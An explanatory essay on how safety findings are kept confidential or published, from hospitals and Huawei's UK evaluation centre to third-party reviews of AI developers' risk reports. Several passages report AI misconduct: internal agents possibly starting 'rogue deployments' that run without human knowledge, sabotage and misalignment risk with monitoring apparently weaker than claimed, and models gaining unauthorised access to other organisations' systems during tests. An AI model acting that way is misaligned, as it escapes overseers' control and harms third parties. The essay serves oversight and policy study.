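A nurse who reports a medication error may worry that the report will become evidence in a lawsuit. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses this with a legal privilege, a right to keep certain information out of court. A hospital sends its error reports and analyses to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed outside body. The organisation looks for patterns across hospitals and advises them on preventing further errors. It can also contribute anonymous data to a national collection.

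Courts and regulators generally can't demand this material, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it without permission can face a fine. Hospitals can't punish staff for reporting to the organisation in good faith. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a judge in a criminal case can allow disclosure after examining the material in private and finding that it contains important evidence that isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

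The privilege covers the hospital's analysis of an error, but not the basic facts. Patients can still obtain their medical records and question witnesses in a lawsuit, and a hospital can't make an existing document secret by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. It must also file any reports that other laws require. Hospitals and patients have fought over which documents the privilege covers. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to create.

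### Telecoms

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, whose equipment was already widespread in British phone and broadband networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England. Its staff examine Huawei's products for weaknesses that a hostile state or criminal could exploit. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff.

*Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, criticised this as self-policing. The committee had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran the centre, and it wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. It also learned that Huawei had only begun releasing all the code the centre needed in March 2012. The report itself shows one way to handle secrets, by marking removed passages with asterisks so that readers can see where something is missing.

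The UK government decided that the evaluation centre's staff should remain Huawei employees. The government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explained that this gave them full access to the company's code and engineers, whereas Huawei's secrecy agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have restricted outsiders. To protect the centre's independence, the government gave GCHQ the leading role in appointing its senior staff and created an oversight board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from government departments, phone companies and Huawei.

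The procedure had four main steps, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020):

1. Staff with the same security clearance as intelligence officers examined Huawei's products and code.
2. They reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw threatened the whole country, they could delay giving Huawei the details while others protected the networks, as happened in 2019.
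3. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.
4. The board told the government's National Security Adviser how far Britain could manage the risks. He passed its report to ministers and a parliamentary committee, and the government published it.

Members of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board couldn't disclose confidential information without its owner's written consent. But the board's terms of reference, reprinted in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), made an exception for the board's report to the National Security Adviser, who decided how widely to distribute it. If members disagreed, GCHQ made the final decision. Huawei could therefore protect its code but couldn't veto a critical conclusion.

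The auditors held security clearances, and the government paid them. They reviewed matters such as the centre's budget, hiring and choice of work. The NCSC, not the auditors, judged whether the centre's technical findings were right. For 2020 the auditors found, among other lapses, that Huawei had delivered six of nine pieces of requested hardware late. The board accepted that this hadn't affected the centre's work, but auditors had reported similar delays in earlier years.

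In 2017 the oversight board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was reassuring about the risks from Huawei's equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with those risks sufficiently. One reason was that Huawei couldn't reliably build exactly the same software twice from the same code, so the centre couldn't prove that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. A board at an AI developer would have a similar problem if the company changed a model between the safety tests and the launch.

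The board's members, including those from Huawei, approved the critical reports of 2018 and 2020 unanimously and decided that neither needed a confidential annex. To justify its conclusion and help phone companies that weren't on the board, the 2020 report described types of flaw, such as weak encryption and default passwords, without explaining how to exploit them. Huawei presented the scrutiny as a strength, claiming in its reply to the 2019 report that its equipment had no "backdoors" and that its "front doors are always open" (Huawei, 2019).

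Publication didn't guarantee better engineering. Huawei fixed the individual flaws the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. In an earlier case, a phone company had installed a product despite problems the centre had found. In July 2020 the government, without the board's involvement, told operators to stop buying some Huawei equipment because new American sanctions would make the equipment harder to assess.

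Britain may handle future cases less openly. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers wanted the power to ban a supplier without naming it publicly or sending it a copy of the order.

| Field | Who sees the raw findings | Who gets a summary | What the public learns | Main limit on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Monitoring committee and its statistician | Sponsor, as a recommendation | Usually the results, after the trial | Trial rules keep interim comparisons from the sponsor |
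| Nuclear power | INPO and plant staff | Other operators and the NRC | Very little from INPO's reports | NRC can't release them without INPO's consent |
| Aviation | NASA's analysts | FAA and airlines | Anonymous reports | FAA can't use most reports to punish people |
| Hospitals | Hospital and patient safety organisation | Other hospitals, as advice or anonymous data | Some national statistics | Courts generally can't demand privileged analyses |
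| Huawei in Britain | Cleared staff at the centre | Government, phone companies and Huawei | Overall assurance and main defects | Members need the owner's consent, except for the board's report |

### Candour and its costs

Denmark provides some of the best evidence that protection encourages people to report. A law that took effect in 2001 let aviation staff report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. In the first year, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 to more than 900. However, the law also made reporting compulsory and penalised people who concealed incidents, so confidentiality doesn't explain the whole increase.

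There is less evidence that companies need the same protection. The judges in *Critical Mass* relied on common sense instead of testimony, and the Huawei case is evidence against the claim. After the damning public report of 2018, Huawei kept working with the centre, which reported many more flaws in 2019 than the year before. But refusing to cooperate would have put Huawei's sales in Britain at risk. This suggests that a government can publish criticism without losing access if the company needs its approval, though a company that shares information voluntarily might well stop after being criticised.

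Confidentiality can also do little about problems that people don't recognise. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospitals' internal systems had recorded only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered during hospital stays. Staff often hadn't thought the events were worth reporting, so fear of lawsuits was evidently not the only obstacle. The data don't prove that the federal privilege failed, because they came from 2008, before it was in full use.

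Secrecy harms people who could have acted on the information. People living near Peach Bottom, for example, had no right to know that INPO had given the plant its lowest grade, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept its advisers' letter about the Fermi reactor from the public. In 2007 NASA refused to release a large survey of pilots about safety problems, partly because the answers might damage public confidence in airlines. It published an edited version after protests in Congress and the press. NASA's secrecy mainly protected the industry's reputation, since the agency could have removed the pilots' names and released the rest.

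Suppose an organisation has 100 serious hazards. If reports are public, staff report 30 hazards and outside pressure gets 90% of those fixed, or 27. If reports are confidential, staff report 80 but managers fix only half, or 40. More hazards are fixed under confidentiality in this case, but publication would be better if managers fixed fewer than about 34% of the hazards reported to them confidentially.

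Secrecy is therefore easier to defend when someone who knows the finding can force a repair. INPO can take a problem to a utility's directors, and the NRC can close a plant. A patient safety organisation can only advise the hospital, so its secrecy is harder to defend when a hospital ignores a serious warning. Aviation avoids some of this conflict because it can publish a hazard without naming the person who made the mistake. A safety board could likewise publish an engineer's report of a dangerous model without naming the engineer, as long as the details of the test don't reveal who ran it.

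## How findings at AI developers are shared and published

Since 2025, Anthropic and other developers have let outside reviewers read some of their confidential safety findings and publish conclusions about them. Reviewers now see far more than before, but the developers still control most of what the public can read.

### What needs protecting

| Material | Danger if it leaks | Who could safely see it |
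|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A thief could run the model without its safeguards | The few engineers who need them; reviewers can test the model without a copy |
| Training methods | Competitors could copy them | Staff, and reviewers with no stake in a competitor |
| Unreleased products | Competitors and investors could act on the news | Staff, directors, reviewers and some officials |
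| Hazardous knowledge, such as steps towards a biological weapon | Somebody could use it to kill people | Vetted specialists at the company or in government |
| Security weaknesses | Attackers could exploit them | Whoever has to repair them, and others after the repair |
| Personal data, such as users' conversations | Harm to the people concerned | A few trained staff; reviewers, after the company removes names |

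Directors and lawmakers need to know that a safeguard failed, how often, and what the company did about it. They seldom need to know how to get past the safeguard, and a company can usually leave that out. Disclosure is harder when the finding itself is confidential. For example, how much AI is speeding up a company's own research is important evidence about risk, but competitors would also like to know it.

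### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of the risk reports that its safety policy now requires. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and another by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

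METR received both the complete draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and the redacted version. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on four points: what kind of material the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any removed passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that the redactions were small and that the public version marked each one where it occurred. Only two affected METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into training Claude Opus 4, and a passage about the differences between that model and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that both should stay secret but asked Anthropic to tell readers what kind of information it had removed, and the company did.

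The reviewers also checked what Anthropic told them. They sent a list of assumptions for the company to confirm, then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen its answers. They managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. Their follow-up questions led Anthropic to recheck one of its answers, find that it might have been wrong, and revise parts of the report.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR informally understood that the review was meant to catch confidential information, not to approve its conclusions. Because METR's conclusion was favourable to Anthropic, this case did little to test that understanding.

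METR's later reviews were more critical. In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The report it reviewed included five passages of non-public evidence. In May METR also agreed that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

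The May review also showed a limit of redaction statements. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, there were no redactions to comment on, and METR did not consider whether Anthropic had been right to leave evidence out. Unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no visible mark, so readers could easily mistake a report without redactions for a complete one.

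In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), working only from the company's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

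Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, but did neither. The statement that it had made no redactions applied only to the review. The public risk report left out examples that made the company look worse.

### Four developers, one report

In February and March 2026, METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would keep running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes what happened next:

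1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company approved the non-public facts about itself that METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote a single public report, which no company had the right to approve. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. The exercise examined companies at a fixed time rather than at a launch, so it covered internal models that a launch review would have missed.

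Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved information for the report. METR named only the four that stayed, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth took part and left after reading its private report. The option to withdraw probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also allowed the company with the worst results to drop out of the sample.

METR also disclosed that it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them. Lawmakers can learn about a common danger from an industry-wide report written on these terms, but a company's directors can learn little from it about whether their own company is the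 worst offender.

### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team also received company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. However, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and it used that right extensively.

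METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

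The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of this. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but called exceeding two overall "plausible". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

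The two versions don't quite contradict each other, but the public one sounds more certain because Anthropic left out the doubt along with the figures. No redaction mark shows the omission, so only someone who had read both versions could point it out.

| METR publication | Non-public material | Company's control over METR's text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Complete report, internal review, written answers, one interview | Could review it; changed nothing | Low risk |
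| Early 2026, four developers | Internal models and company information | Could withhold its own non-public facts, but not block the report | Small rogue deployments plausible, robust ones not |
| 20 October 2026 | Complete risk report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | Probably low risk, but inadequate evidence |
| 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data and the private risk report | Could redact non-public facts; removed most of the key evidence on research speed | Low risk in July, but a warning threshold possibly crossed |

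### Reasons for redaction, and replies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. The company described the November redactions as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". There is a safety argument for this, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up could make the danger worse. But a company could use the same argument to protect almost any commercial advantage, so someone outside the company needs to judge each use of it, as METR did in 2025.

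In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, for three reasons. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, since sharing secrets with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, can't help set standards without the evidence. Publication also lets people judge the reviewers, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts some limits. For example, METR published its methods for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but not its code or the instructions it gave to AI models.

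The November assessment supports her last reason in particular. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A summary by one group of experts is a poor substitute for letting others examine the evidence when even those with full access are unsure how to interpret it.

The other readers could be members of Congress rather than the general public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He wants Congress to see the whole document and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena Anthropic. Congress can also hear from reviewers, as it did when METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 (*Chris Painter's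 testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But a reviewer at a public hearing has to leave out whatever the company has told them in confidence.

### How METR keeps secrets

METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) explains that staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers testing a model can see its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

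Some of the rules cover less obvious leaks. Staff shouldn't confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could then work out which ones they can access. They should also avoid betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge about.

METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on a developer. This protects developers, but a researcher who sees something alarming can't hint at it and has to get it into an official publication.

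In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May other attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. A reviewer that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, which is a reason to let reviewers work on a company's own systems instead of sending them copies.

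### Redaction under the law

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how much a company can mislead readers through selective editing.

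These rules would have allowed most of the redactions that METR reviewed. But SB 53 doesn't require an outsider to compare the two versions or to state whether the missing passages affect the conclusion. In that respect, METR's voluntary reviews provide more assurance than the law does.

Under the EU's AI Act, the regulator receives more information than the public. Officials may request only what is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but they may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. A company therefore can't cite confidentiality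 as a general reason to keep a required report from the AI Office, though the public depends on the office to notice if a summary is misleading.

### Graded access and compliance reviews

Reviewers need more access for some questions than for others. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, with access increasing at each level. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Knowing the level would help readers interpret a favourable verdict, because "we found no problem" means less from a reviewer who saw one document than from one who spent months inside the company.

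A compliance review checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues expected such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warned of costs, damage to reputations and new security risks. They outlined minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in what the reviewer sees and how much the public learns, among other things. Anthropic's annual check of its procedures is a fairly narrow example. Cotra doubts that verification should be the priority yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She would prefer outsiders to investigate the open questions directly.

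Preparing for a reviewer can also reveal problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had missed some records. Staff found those records in August while collecting material for METR, and identified a fourth incident.

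Critics question whether a reviewer can be independent when the company controls its access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

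METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although developers let it use their models for free. METR's *Updates* list about $71 million in donor commitments over six months in 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it does need their permission, on terms that vary by project. METR (2026) published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic edit the text before METR approved it. METR's critical reviews are evidence against the stronger claim that it is too close to Anthropic to find fault with the company, although Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything.

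### Protection for staff who disclose risks

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of both its public and private reports. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had reported violations of its safety policy related to sabotage risk. The company replied that nobody had, and METR had to rely on that answer.

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

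This protection covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with suitable authority. An engineer who went to a journalist couldn't rely on it. A METR researcher with employee-like access probably couldn't either, because the researcher isn't an employee.

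Federal trade secret law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This exception may not apply when an AI model is dangerous but nobody has broken the law. EU law is broader because it covers contractors and can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it too is limited to breaches of particular laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026.

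### One finding, four versions

Suppose that testers find a weakness in a model's safeguard against helping with biological weapons. The safeguard fails on 14 of 200 test requests, or 7%, and the company's framework allows 1%. The company could describe this hypothetical finding to four kinds of reader as follows:

| Reader | Text | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The filter let through 14 of 200 requests, or 7%, and our limit is 1%. All 14 were disguised by the method in the restricted file. It checks messages one at a time. Retrain it on whole conversations, then try 300 new requests. | Commercial plans |
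| Directors | A safeguard against biological misuse failed 7% of the time, and our limit is 1%. Repairs will take four weeks, but the launch is in two. The head of safeguards wants to delay. The head of product wants to launch for selected customers. Staff already use the model. | The disguise |
| Lawmaker, in a closed briefing | In our next model, a safeguard against biological misuse failed 7% of the time, and our limit is 1%. We know of no harm, so the law may not require an incident report. We have delayed the launch and restricted internal use. Other developers may have the same weakness. | The disguise, and who argued for what |
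| Public, after the repair | Before launch, a safeguard against biological misuse failed on 14 of 200 test requests, above our 1% limit. We delayed the launch and repaired it. It then blocked all 300 new requests. An external reviewer has read the full account and agrees that our redactions don't affect the conclusion. | The disguise, the internal debate and customer plans |

The failure rate and the limit appear in every version, so readers who compared them would find no contradiction. Like the British board that oversaw Huawei's equipment, the company describes the type of flaw without explaining how to exploit it. It omits the names of people who disagreed from the last two versions so that staff will keep speaking frankly to the directors.

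The public version should include the number of new requests tested, because it lets readers judge the repair and doesn't help attackers. Without that number, "we found no further failures" could mean very little. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the filter would still have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of passing a test of 50 requests. With 300 requests, the chance falls to about 5%.

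The timing needs as much care as the wording. Engineers should read their version the same day, and directors should read theirs before anyone decides about the launch. The company shouldn't wait for the repair to brief the lawmaker, because other developers may need a warning. The public version is part of the launch report, which wouldn't exist if the company abandoned the model, so the company should commit to a publication date that doesn't depend on a launch.
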